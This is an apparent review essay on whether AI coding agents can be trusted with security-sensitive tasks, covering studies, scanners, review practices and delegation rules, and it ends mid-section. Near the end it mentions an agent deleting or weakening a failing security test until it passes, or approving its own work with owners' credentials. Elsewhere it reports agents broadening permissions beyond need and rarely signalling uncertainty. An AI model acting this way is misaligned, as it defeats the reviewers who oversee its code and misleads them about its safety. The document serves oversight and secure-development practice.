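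Agents often edit such files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 8,031 of 33,596 agent pull requests (24%) changed YAML files. GitHub Actions uses YAML, but so do many other tools, so the share that changed build workflows must be lower.

The most common smell in Sakib and colleagues' study often arises when a build workflow refers to an outside step by a movable label such as "v4". The same weakness accounted for a third of Baumann and colleagues' scanner findings. Both agents in Sharma and colleagues' study used such labels in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs, so current models still do this. The danger in any single case is usually small, because it depends on the step's owner turning hostile or losing control of the account. The workflow could instead name the exact saved version of the step, but it would then miss later security fixes until someone updated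 it.

*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) found that older agents, using models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, also took insecure actions while setting up software, in 21% of runs across 93 tasks.

Teams can also define their cloud servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform then creates whatever the files describe. If an agent adds a line that lets the invoice service read every file the shop stores, instead of only the invoices, the invoice page will work just as well. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) draws on 349,156 pull requests that changed such files. The number with signs of an agent's work rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026.

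Most of the agents' pull requests came from developers' own accounts, and only traces in the commits revealed the agent. An estimated 14.2% of these broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of pull requests written by people. After allowing for labelling errors, the researchers couldn't establish that the difference was real. Among pull requests that agents had openly labelled or opened themselves, 9.5% broadened permissions, about the same as for people.

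The type of task mattered more. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their pull requests broadened permissions. Many of those changes were probably necessary, since a new service needs permission to read its data, but Barrak and colleagues didn't measure how many granted more than the task required. Within the same projects, maintainers merged the undisclosed agents' permission-broadening changes about as often as people's, even though agents' pull requests overall were about four times as long.

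## Do security instructions, scanners and human review make delegation safe?

Security instructions, scanners and human review each remove some of the flaws in agents' code, but a team can't rely on any of them to catch a missing access rule. Instructions help most when an agent builds an application from scratch, and do little when it adds a feature to a large existing project. In a recent test, two static analysers found none of 30 known access-control flaws. People take longer over agents' security-related changes than over other changes, but a decision to merge is poor evidence that the code is safe.

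### Hints on the SusVibes tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of security hint on the 186 SusVibes tasks, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. For the first, they gave the agent a list of the CWE categories in the benchmark, and it chose those that seemed relevant to its task before writing the code with those risks in mind. For the second, they told the agent which category of flaw the task targeted. A real team could seldom give the second hint, because it would have to know in advance which kind of flaw the agent was going to introduce.

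| Security guidance | Working code | Correct and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks the likely risks | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the risk for the agent raised the share of tasks with correct and secure code by 3.3 points, or about six tasks. Letting the agent pick the risks lowered the share with working code by 7.0 points, or about 13 tasks. Because the agent attempted each task only once, the six-task gain could be partly luck. The trial also measures only the effect of adding specific hints to the general reminder.

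Even when the agent knew the category of the flaw, 73% of its working solutions were insecure. An agent may know that a password check can leak information through its timing and still overlook the branch that returns too early. The agent also had trouble guessing the category. It picked 7.2 categories per task, when the average task had 1.1, and even in the solutions that turned out secure, it missed about a third of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the hints helped the agent defend against the flaw but also made it concentrate so much on security that it neglected some of what the feature had to do.

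### One paragraph of requirements

A longer instruction did better on new applications. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 build six small web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard, twice each. One prompt described only the application's functions. The other added security requirements, the same for all six applications, such as checking each user's access to each resource, refusing access by default and storing passwords as salted hashes.

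Andročec scanned the code, probed the running applications and tested them by hand. He confirmed 51 flaws in the versions without the requirements and 24 in the versions with them. All 13 flaws that he rated critical or high were in the versions without the requirements.

Andročec generated each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. If the requirements had no effect, though, the versions with them would have only a one in 64 chance of coming out ahead in all six pairs. A bigger weakness is that he alone decided which findings were real and how severe they were.

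Andročec's follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), tested two agents with two prompts on 100 specifications, producing 400 applications. Adding one paragraph of security requirements to the prompt cut the number of scanner findings per application by 35% (95% interval 29% to 40%). The effect was about the same for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the findings, so the reduction in actual risk may be different.

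The small study found no severe flaws, but this one did. With the paragraph, high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but high-severity warnings about outside packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents declared more than six packages per application, up from about three, so the number of warnings per package didn't rise.

Some of the new packages served no purpose. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described applications without users, accounts or sessions. In the 38 comparable pairs built from them, 36 applications declared a login or session package when the prompt included the security paragraph, compared with 17 when it didn't. The paragraph called for password hashing and secure session cookies, and the agents apparently treated these as features to build. If an agent then builds a login system that nobody asked for, it also gives attackers another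 entry point.

Three packages, including the password-hashing library bcrypt, accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came only from newly added packages. Other packages do the same jobs without the build tools that triggered the warnings. All 67 applications that used at least one of the three had high-severity package warnings, while the 12 that used only the alternatives had none. Naming one of the alternatives in the prompt might avoid most of these warnings, but Andročec grouped the packages after seeing the results, and 12 applications is a small sample.

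### Why the results differ

Andročec's explanation is that the agents in his studies were choosing an application's defaults, such as its cookie settings, security headers and error pages. A general paragraph about security can influence those choices, and most of the reduction in his large study came from them. In a SusVibes project, developers made these choices years ago, and the flaw is in the logic of one feature. His own results partly fit this explanation, since the paragraph removed about 40% of findings in the simpler applications but only 26% to 30% in the more complex ones, a difference he considers suggestive.

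The studies also measure different things. Andročec counted findings, so an application that loses five minor flaws but keeps a serious one counts as improved. SusVibes tests for one known flaw, so other security improvements don't affect the score. Andročec checked that the applications ran and, in the small study, that their main functions worked. But he didn't use a full set of functional tests, so he could have missed a functional loss like the one on SusVibes.

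The choice of model may also matter. Andročec notes that in BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not other models.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of security instructions affects whether agents write secure code. The researchers gave three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code) the same short Python tasks with increasingly specific guidance, and counted how often the agents wrote code that worked but contained the security flaw being tested. All three agents ran on one open model, Qwen3.6.

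| Guidance in the prompt | Attempts that worked but contained the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the OWASP principles relevant to the flaw | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for this task | 6.9% |

Only the last two rows differ clearly from no guidance. A published principle might require access control on every request but leave the agent to decide what that means for its code. An instruction such as "Customers may open only the invoices for their own orders" leaves far less to decide. But the researchers could write the most effective instructions only because they already knew which flaw each task tended to produce. The bicycle shop's owner would have to anticipate, before the agent started, that one customer might open another's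 invoice.

### Agents that learn from their own failures

A failing security test can also serve as an instruction. When Guo and colleagues showed agents the failing tests, the agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws without breaking the code's functionality. In a new session, however, they made the same kind of mistake on a related task in 26.7% of attempts, almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%). The agents had memory features, but none of them recorded the lesson unless the researchers asked them to.

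PRECEPT tries to make such lessons last. It gives an agent a library of security principles to read at the start of every task, and revises the library in a loop:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks with the current library, and the tests record which solutions work and which are secure.
2. Separate instances of the same model look for the cause of each failure. The library may have lacked a principle for the situation, or the agent may not have opened the right document. A principle may also have been too vague to produce the right check, or so strict that the code rejected valid input.
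3. They draft a revision that covers a class of code and states where the principle applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. The draft may not contain names or details from the training tasks.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the old and the revised library. PRECEPT keeps the revision only if it appears to help and the amount of working code hasn't clearly fallen more than three points below what the agent achieves with no library.

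The starting library of principles came from published sources such as OWASP. One principle was that the agent should validate the address a page redirects visitors to, but the agent's code still redirected to any address. The revised principle specified when this applies (when the redirect's target comes from the visitor's request) and what to check.

On 129 tasks from families that the agents hadn't trained on, the share of working solutions that were secure rose from 80–82% to 97–98.5%. The share of all solutions that were both correct and secure rose less, from 37–42% to 48–51%, because about half of the solutions still didn't work. After the agents had fixed a flaw, they repeated that kind of flaw in 11.5% of later attempts, down from 26.7%.

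These gains depend on trustworthy functional and security tests for every training task, and a library can cover only what the tests check. Most of the results come from one model writing single Python functions. Each agent learned one library, which took at least 35,600 runs.

The method has so far failed on the kind of work that matters most for delegation. Guo and colleagues applied it to SusVibes, using 88 tasks for training and 48 from other projects for testing. The share of working code that was secure was 13.5% without a library and 13.0% with one learned from the training tasks. This was one short run that could have detected only a large effect. To find out why the method failed, the researchers also examined the 30 test tasks where the code worked but was insecure. In about half of them, a secure solution required knowledge of how the project enforces security, such as the permission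 rules of Wagtail, a program for managing websites. On ten of the 30, the agent never opened a library document.

An access rule for the bicycle shop is knowledge of this kind. Somebody would have to write a security test for the rule before the agent could learn it through PRECEPT, and that person could then also put the rule in the ticket.

### What scanners have to match

A pattern scanner searches code for known patterns, such as a password written into a file or a debugging mode left on. A data-flow tool tracks outside data through variables and function calls, and warns if the data reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command, without first going through a safe function. This works for injection because in every program, a visitor's text must never become part of a command.

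On the invoice page, a visitor supplies an order number, and the program uses it to look up an order. If the code uses a parameterized query, the number reaches the database safely and a data-flow tool correctly raises no warning. Ana's request for Ben's invoice follows the same path as her request for her own. The flaw is that the code never checks whether the order belongs to the customer who is signed in. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) explains that a tool that checks authorization must establish whose value the program is using, as well as whether the value came from outside.

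Even a tool that can recognise such comparisons must determine which ones the program should make. Some tools infer this from the rest of the code. If nine addresses that return customer records check the owner and a tenth doesn't, the tool can flag the tenth. This should help catch protections that an agent applied in one place and forgot in another, a mistake Deng and colleagues found in their live applications. The method gives no warning if the agent left out the check everywhere, or consistently applied a rule that the application's owner never intended.

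*ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool built for this problem, compared it with others on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws.

| Tool | Flaws found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Two general static analysers, including Semgrep | 0 |
| A language-model agent without special tools | 3 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 |

The static analysers scanned all the flawed code. Semgrep alone raised 6,398 warnings across the 30 vulnerable versions, or more than 200 per version, and none identified the flaw in question. The shop's owner would learn almost nothing about her access rules from a clean scan, and going through a long list of warnings could take up the time she needed to check the rules herself. The specialised tool did much better but still missed 11, and its creators ran the comparison.

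Scanners that probe a running application have a similar problem. They can detect a missing security header or an injected command that takes effect, but Andročec points out that they can't determine the intended access rules. When a scanner requests an invoice and receives it, nothing in the response indicates that the shop should have refused.

### GitHub's checks and AI reviewers

By default, GitHub checks its own agent's work for flawed code, exposed keys and vulnerable packages. The code check uses CodeQL, a static analyser, and the package check looks for malware and published flaws rated high or critical. A second AI, Copilot code review, also examines the code. The agent tries to fix whatever these checks find before it completes the pull request. A team can switch off any of the checks.

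The checks are better at catching the problems with keys and packages than the problem with the invoice page. An agent that picks a package version with a known critical flaw should get a warning, though a flaw rated medium falls below the threshold. CodeQL, secret scanning, the package check and the AI reviewer all lack access to the shop's unwritten policy, but the AI reviewer could still notice that the page never compares the two customers.

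General results for AI reviewers are encouraging. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. Grok 4.6 found the vulnerability in 78.1% of them, GLM 5.3 in 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 74.0%.

However, a team still has to pick the important finding out of the report. Opus 5.5 listed the vulnerability first for only about half of the changes. When it missed the vulnerability, it still reported other findings in 63 of 69 cases, so a report with findings may still lack the one that matters. It reported only 13% fewer findings on the repaired versions of the same changes, which suggests that most of its findings concerned something other than the vulnerability.

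These rates cover vulnerabilities in general and are very different from the three in 30 that an agent without special tools found in *ABSENTIA*. The two tests may have used models of different strength. The kind of flaw and the amount of code to search probably matter too. A pull request shows an agent which lines changed, whereas the disclosed access-control flaws could be anywhere in a project.

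A reviewer who focuses narrowly on the change can miss defects that involve other code. *CR-Bench* (2026), which covers defects of all kinds, found that AI reviewers have trouble with some defects that depend on outside knowledge or on code beyond the pull request. The eleven old addresses that one of Deng and colleagues' applications left unprotected were in unchanged code, so a reviewer who saw only the new lines would have had no reason to check them.

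### How people review agents' security changes

GitHub requires a person to review and merge its agent's pull requests. Neither the agent nor the user who assigned the task can approve them, so a project that requires approval must get it from someone else.

Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, mostly from the middle of 2025, and recorded how people handled them. People merged 61.5% of those that had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security-related pull requests and about seven minutes for the others. The security-related ones also received more comments, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0.

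Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people scrutinise agents' security work more closely. The merge rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because three-quarters of the closed security pull requests had long descriptions, and pull requests with long descriptions are merged less often whatever their subject.

| Length of description | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
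| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

If the other pull requests had matched the security-related ones in their mix of lengths, people would have merged about 66% of them, narrowing the gap in merge rates from 15.8 percentage points to 4.6.

For people's pull requests in the same projects, the gap between security-related and other changes was 4.3 points. Siddiq and colleagues say the penalty for security work is 3.7 times as large for agents as for people, but that figure uses the unadjusted 15.8-point gap for agents. They didn't report the gap for people by description length, so it's unclear how much of the difference between agents and people would remain after adjusting for length. Length also partly reflects which agent did the work. The median description was 42 words for Codex's security changes and 421 for Claude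 Code's, and people merged Codex's far more often.

Among the signals available when the pull request opened, title length had the strongest association with rejection in one of the study's models. A security-related word in the title had almost no association with it. Rejected changes were larger, averaging 2,720 lines compared with 1,873 for merged ones. None of these signals predicts rejection well. The most accurate model was right 71% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "merged".

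Pull requests that added new security features, such as login mechanisms, took the longest to close, with a median of ten hours. Those that changed security settings and compliance files took a median of 52 minutes. Reviewers may judge risk by how much a change adds, but a one-line settings change can be just as dangerous.

### Why a merge doesn't mean the code is safe

Siddiq and colleagues recorded maintainers' decisions to merge or reject changes, but did not test whether the code was secure. A maintainer may reject a sound change because it is too long to check, or merge a flawed one because it is short and passes its tests. A higher merge rate could therefore mean that an agent writes safer code or that its mistakes are harder to notice.

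Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined the code in 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and found that 104 of the pull requests (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning. People merged many of the flawed pull requests. When they rejected a security-related pull request, the reason was often inactivity or missing tests.

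More than a third of the warnings behind the 15.4% figure concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which can let an outsider slow a program down but seldom expose data, so the figure isn't a rate of exploitable flaws. Still, these pull requests were meant to address security, so their reviewers had good reason to look for such problems.

Reviewers also missed flaws in earlier cases. In Sakib and colleagues' study, reviewers and security tools reported only 14 of the 74 genuine credentials, and Cloudflare's specialist did not notice that a check he considered essential was missing.

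The amount of recorded review also varies widely. Kraishan found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews each, so "human review" may range from a single click to several rounds of comments, depending on the team.

People may also trust the code too much, as participants with an AI assistant did in a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues. But the participants were writing the programs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers of agents' finished pull requests are overconfident.

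Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely indicated uncertainty in the sessions they recorded, which gives some reason to expect the problem to persist. They argue that this leaves the user to catch unsafe code. If the agent that wrote the invoice page had said it was unsure who else might need access, the owner would have known where to look. To test overconfidence better, researchers could ask people to review agents' pull requests with known flaws and state how confident they are, then compare that confidence with the flaws they caught.

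### Do the gaps overlap?

Another check helps most when it catches what the others miss. Suppose 100 of an agent's changes each contain a flaw, and an AI reviewer misses 25 of them while a person misses 40. If the misses are unrelated, about ten flaws get past both. If the person also misses all 25 that the AI reviewer missed, 25 get through and the human review catches no additional flaws.

For ordinary flaws, each method seems to catch some that the others miss. Of the 75 flaws that Andročec confirmed in his small study, static scanners alone found 28, probes of the running application alone found 24, and manual tests alone found 11. Exactly two of the methods found each of the remaining 12. The most serious flaw let an outsider forge another user's sign-in token. Andročec confirmed it by hand, and no scanner had reported that it allowed account takeover.

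Missing access rules are different. For example, the shop's owner wants the cycling club's treasurer to see the club's orders but not its members' private orders, and she hasn't written this rule down.

| Safeguard | What it does well | Why it could miss the treasurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| General security instructions | Improve the defaults of new applications | They require access control but don't contain the shop's rule |
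| Static scanners | Find known patterns and unsafe data flows | The code contains a permission check and no unsafe data flow |
| Package and secret checks | Find known vulnerable versions and exposed keys | The flaw involves neither |
| AI review | Finds many flaws in changed code | Nothing it reads says which orders are private |
| Human review | Can draw on knowledge that isn't in the code | The reviewer may not know the rule or may forget it |

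The safeguards in the first four rows all fail because the same fact is missing, so using all four gives little more protection than using one. Only the human reviewer might already know the fact. The owner knows it best, but if she assigned the ticket to GitHub's agent, someone else has to give the required approval. That person brings a fresh perspective but may never have heard of the treasurer.

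## How can a team tell in advance which tasks to keep?

A team can tell only roughly from a ticket whether an agent will get the change wrong. In the largest study of what predicts a flaw, flawed patches touched more files than other patches, but the difference is too small to separate safe tasks from risky ones. Published rules mostly sort tasks by subject or by the folder they change. The rules consistently require extra care with login code but differ on tickets whose wording hides their effect on security.

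### Flaws in 21,000 repairs

Sajadi and colleagues looked for flaws in patches for 21,294 SWE-bench issues, each of which came with the fix the project's developers had merged. Llama 3.3 wrote a patch for every issue. For 2,294 of them, the researchers also examined patches by GPT-5.4 nano, along with published patches by four agent programs.

The researchers ran three static scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit) on every changed file, before and after the patch, and counted only new warnings. A file stayed in the study if at least two scanners had flagged it. One of them then read the code and discarded false alarms, such as warnings about a weak hash function that served no security purpose.

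| Who wrote the patches | Issues in the set | Confirmed flaws | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers, same 2,294 issues | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Three issues accounted for 35 of OpenHands' 44 flaws, so it stands out less than the total suggests. For one issue, it produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines. In another case, it bypassed Django's database layer and wrote the database command by hand.

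About 0.6% of Llama's patches contained a confirmed flaw, compared with 0.06% of the developers'. Both rates are far lower than those on SusVibes, but SWE-bench issues are much more like a project's ordinary repairs than SusVibes tasks are, because SusVibes is a collection of past failures. The rates also include patches that didn't work, and the four agent programs resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues.

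The elevenfold gap between Llama and the developers is less certain than it looks. The scanners raised almost as many warnings about the developers' patches (1,398) as about Llama's (1,440), and most of the gap appeared when the researchers required two scanners to agree. They later rechecked 60 discarded warnings and found that six were real, four of them in developers' patches. That sample is too small to give a rate, but if just one in fifty of all the discarded warnings were real, the developers would have about 40 flaws and Llama about 160, a ratio of four.

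The models are also old. The study covers Llama 3.3 and three agent programs that ran on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Its counts are weak evidence of how often a current agent introduces a flaw, though the features associated with flaws may have changed less.

### What flawed patches had in common

The researchers compared the flawed patches with all patches from the same system. These are the results for Llama, which had by far the most flawed patches.

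| Average per patch | Flawed patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| Lines of Python written | 1,740 | 2,218 |
| Complexity of the functions | 2.88 | 3.02 |
| Configuration files changed | 0 | 0.007 |

Flawed patches changed more files on average than other patches for all six AI systems, although four systems had only two to four flawed patches each. Most other measures did not predict flaws well. Llama's flawed patches had fewer lines than its other patches, but Llama had to return whole files, so the line count probably reflects file length more than the size of the change. Complexity made no significant difference for Llama.

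Edits to configuration files didn't predict flaws in Llama's patches and only weakly predicted them in OpenHands'. Such edits could still be unsafe, because the scanners checked mainly for dangerous operations in code, and one reads only Python. They could easily miss a setting that makes a folder of invoices public.

Cliff's delta, which the researchers used to measure the difference in file count, was 0.2 for Llama. This means that if someone picks one flawed patch and one patch at random, the flawed one is 20 percentage points more likely to have changed more files than to have changed fewer.

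Suppose, in an invented example with the same effect size, that 60 out of 10,000 patches are flawed. A team sends the 2,000 patches that change the most files to a careful reviewer, and these include 24 of the flawed ones. This rule doubles the share of flawed patches in the reviewer's pile, from 0.6% to 1.2%, so it can help the team decide what to read first. But even if the reviewer catches all 24, the other 36 flawed patches get through with less attention, so the team can't use the rule to decide which patches to leave unread.

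The number of files Llama changed also depended largely on the task. Llama received exactly the files that the developers' fix had changed, so it changed more files when the repair had to cover more of them. A team usually learns how many files a repair involves only after someone has planned it. Part of the association may also come from the method, since a patch that changes more files gives two scanners more chances to flag the same file.

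The study offers little evidence on whether vague bug reports make flawed patches more likely. Only 40 of the 101 reports behind Llama's flawed patches described what the software was supposed to do, but the researchers didn't label the reports behind sound patches, which may have been just as vague. Issues with a code example accounted for 47.4% of flawed patches and 58.6% of all issues, a very weak association. Project size, complexity and number of contributors showed no significant association with flawed patches.

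For access control, the biggest limitation is that such scanners seldom find missing access checks, as the *ABSENTIA* comparison showed. The flaws they found in Llama's patches were mostly command injection and other dangerous uses of input. A change that adds an invoice page but lets users open any customer's invoice might touch only one or two files, so a team that relied on the file count would rank it among the safest changes.

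Sajadi and colleagues suggest limiting the size of a patch and the number of files it may change, and having a human review tasks on which an agent repeatedly fails the tests. They haven't tested these safeguards. A size limit would have stopped the 500,000-line patch but not the invoice page.

### What the makers of agents advise

Most published advice starts from the subject of the task. GitHub's list of work that developers may choose to keep includes security, personal data, authentication, production-critical issues and incident response (dealing with an outage or a break-in). It also includes tasks that need deep knowledge of the field and broad changes that span several repositories. GitHub sells the agent and would gain from wider use, so its advice to hold some work back deserves attention. But it offers the list as a suggestion and gives no failure rates for those tasks.

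In a booklet about its own teams, Anthropic recommends letting Claude Code work alone on prototypes and on features at the edge of a product, such as keyboard shortcuts. For core business logic and critical fixes, which GitHub's list would leave to a person, Anthropic's developers give the agent detailed instructions and watch it work. The agent still writes most of that code.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a later guide for companies, allows more delegation. Once a team has good tests and automatic safeguards, the agent can apply routine edits without asking. Work is routine if it has a tight specification, existing tests cover the code, and the "blast radius" is small, so a mistake can't do much damage. The playbook reserves human review for "regulated and critical code" and sends higher-risk plans to a technical lead or an architect. The hard part is deciding what counts as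 higher risk, which each organisation has to do itself.

The playbook argues that people can't read every line once agents write most of the code. At Anthropic, for example, an agent now lands 65% of the Claude Code team's pull requests for product engineering, as Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The figure doesn't show how many of those pull requests affected security or how closely anyone read them.

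Independent practitioners tend to be stricter. In *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them*, O'Flaherty quotes one who tells developers to write login, cryptography and system-level code themselves. Berkeley Lab lets its staff use agents for such code but asks them to take extra care with login, cryptography, database commands, shell commands, text-matching patterns and file paths. That list is more practical than "anything to do with security" because a reviewer can recognise most of its items in the code. But it covers only operations that appear in a change, so a reviewer relying on it could overlook a missing ownership check.

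### Government agencies, security groups and the Linux kernel

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sets out the broadest restriction. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States co-wrote the guidance, which advises organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the invoice ticket and much of the shop's other work.

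It's unclear how far the agencies meant this to apply to writing code. Their examples are agents that act directly in live systems, such as by approving payments or installing updates on company computers. An agent's pull request can't affect the shop's customers until someone merges it. The agencies mainly worry about what an agent can access and do. A team can follow that part of the advice by keeping live data and real keys away from the agent, but the code it writes can still expose data later.

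Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, has been more hopeful about AI-written software. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in March 2026 about insecure code that nobody has looked at but also saw promise in well-trained tools, according to Computer Weekly. The Record reports that the NCSC called for AI systems that write secure code by default and for more automated review and testing. This advice is more about tools than about which tasks to withhold from them.

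OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source software security, also concentrates on how to instruct an assistant. Its guide supplies a long sample of security instructions and warns users not to copy the irrelevant parts, which can lead an assistant to produce unnecessary or incorrect code. Andročec later measured a similar problem when agents added login packages to applications without users. OpenSSF says its recommendations rest on expert opinion and the literature. Most rules about delegation have the same basis, since hardly anyone has compared teams that follow a rule with teams that don't.

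OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* gives the most specific advice on what people should do themselves. It recommends that developers hand-write the security tests for authentication, authorisation, input validation and cryptography. An agent shouldn't write both the sensitive code and its tests without independent verification, because it may test for what the code does instead of what the code should do. Under this rule, the shop's owner could delegate the invoice page but would have to write the test in which Ana requests Ben's invoice.

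The Linux kernel project requires a person to answer for AI-generated code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A person has to add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility. The rule came out of a developers' meeting in 2025 and appeared with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

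The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* doesn't put any part of the kernel off limits, but it lets each maintainer reject AI-written code outright or ask for extra testing. It tells contributors to expect more scrutiny when a tool has generated more of their contribution, and not to submit anything they can't understand and defend. A team could apply that last test before delegating a task, and keep the task if nobody on the team could explain the finished change to a sceptical colleague, because nobody would be able to review it either.

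### When the advice is to let the agent fix it

Some of the same organisations encourage people to use agents for security work. GitHub, for example, suggests using its agent for dependency upgrades and security-related fixes. The kernel goes further and requires an AI assistant that finds a bug to write a fix too, because an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always repair it. The assistant must never send the fix itself. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC advises organisations that use AI to search for flaws to start with the parts of their systems that outsiders can reach, and to check the results with both AI and human review.

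The apparent contradiction is better explained by what comes with a vulnerability report than by commercial interest. Someone who reports a vulnerability has already worked out what the program should refuse, and the kernel project asks for a reproducer, a small program that demonstrates the bug. The agent can run it again after the repair. A request for a new feature seldom comes with anything like that. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation because, although vendors have a commercial reason to offer agents for repairs, the kernel project has nothing to sell.

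Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their agents repaired most flaws once the researchers showed them the failing security tests, though repairs may be harder in a large project than in a short Python task. The label "security" is a poor basis for deciding what to delegate because it covers both a repair with a failing test and a new login page with an unwritten rule. A team learns more by asking whether someone has already written down what the code must reject.

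### Enforcing a rule by path and approval

A rule in a handbook works only if people remember it, but code-hosting services can enforce part of it. The project lists code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files and folders, in a file called CODEOWNERS. If the main branch requires their approval, nobody can merge a change to the shop's login folder until one of its owners approves it.

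OWASP recommends code owners for build workflows, deployment scripts and files of standing instructions for agents. A change to those instructions can affect everything the agent writes afterwards. Code owners also help catch edits nobody asked for. According to OWASP, the most common failure in reviews of agents' work is that people check the requested change and miss what the agent altered elsewhere.

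Pan (2026), in *codeowners for the fleet*, proposes that the ownership rules should also set how much review an agent's change needs in each folder:

| Part of the project | Review before merging |
|---|---|
| Generated files, lists of exact package versions, pure reformatting | Automated checks and approval by the person sponsoring the change |
| Ordinary application code | Automated review, then one person from the team that owns the code |
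| Login, billing, database migrations and other sensitive code | Full review by that team |

Pan says that teams are converging on such a scheme but gives it as a sketch, without figures on how well it works.

The second safeguard is a protected main branch. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that GitHub's agent can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and that the project's branch protections and required checks still apply to it. GitHub's requirement for a second approver complicates Pan's lightest level of review, because if the sponsor gave the agent the task, somebody else has to approve even a change that only reformats a file.

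A rule that requires "one approval" can also fail to involve a person, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* therefore recommends requiring approval from code owners, giving every path an owner, and making sure that all the owners are people. New commits should cancel earlier approvals, because otherwise an agent could add code after the review. Nobody should be able to bypass the rules, and agents shouldn't have access to the owners' credentials, which they could use to approve their own work.

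These settings guarantee only that a person with the right responsibility clicked the button. Merge records in earlier studies show that the person may not have read the code or known the access rule.

### A new entry point in an ordinary file

Path rules miss sensitive code outside the folders they cover. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner requires a specialist's approval for changes to the login folder, the payments folder and the build workflows. The agent adds the invoice download to a file in the orders folder, next to the code that lists a customer's past orders. It uses the existing sign-in, so it doesn't change the login code. The pull request creates a new way to reach customers' addresses, but the rules don't require a specialist to review the change.

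Anthropic's sample review contains a similar case, in which a fictional insurance company adds a panel that shows customers the status of their claims. One finding is in an ordinary file that handles web requests, and nothing in the file's name suggests a privacy problem. If an error occurs, the code logs the insurer's whole internal response, including the policyholder's name.

Path rules also create work where there is little risk. Fixing a typo in a comment in the login folder would need the specialist's approval. If this happens every day, she may start to approve such changes without opening them, and the rule would then give less protection against risky changes.

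Giving every path an owner, as Anthropic recommends, ensures that someone approves the invoice page. But that person might be whoever looks after orders, and might not think about access at all. The shop could instead declare all its web addresses in one file owned by the security specialist. Adding a page would then require a change to that file, which the specialist would have to approve. This works for the invoice download. It doesn't work for the photo import if the import uses an existing review form and adds only a connection from the server to an address the customer chose.

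A team can also sort changes by what they contain. *The End of Code Review* (Vaughan, 2026) proposes a setup for OpenAI's Codex in which a script scores the risk of each edit. Edits to style, tests and documentation go to an AI reviewer, and changes to logic go to a more thorough one. A person reviews anything that affects security, infrastructure or APIs. The value of this design depends on how well the script recognises risky edits.

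Such a script should detect a new entry point more easily than a missing check. A tool can search a change for a new web address, package or outgoing connection, but a missing ownership check leaves no code to search for. The script therefore only has to detect that the invoice page is new, not judge whether it is safe, and send it to someone who will ask OWASP's questions about what the change has opened.

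Vaughan's lowest-risk category includes changes to tests, so it would cover an agent deleting a failing security test or weakening it until it passes. OWASP wants a person to review every change an agent makes to the tests.

### Five tickets, four answers

Suppose the shop's task list contains these five tickets on a Monday morning:

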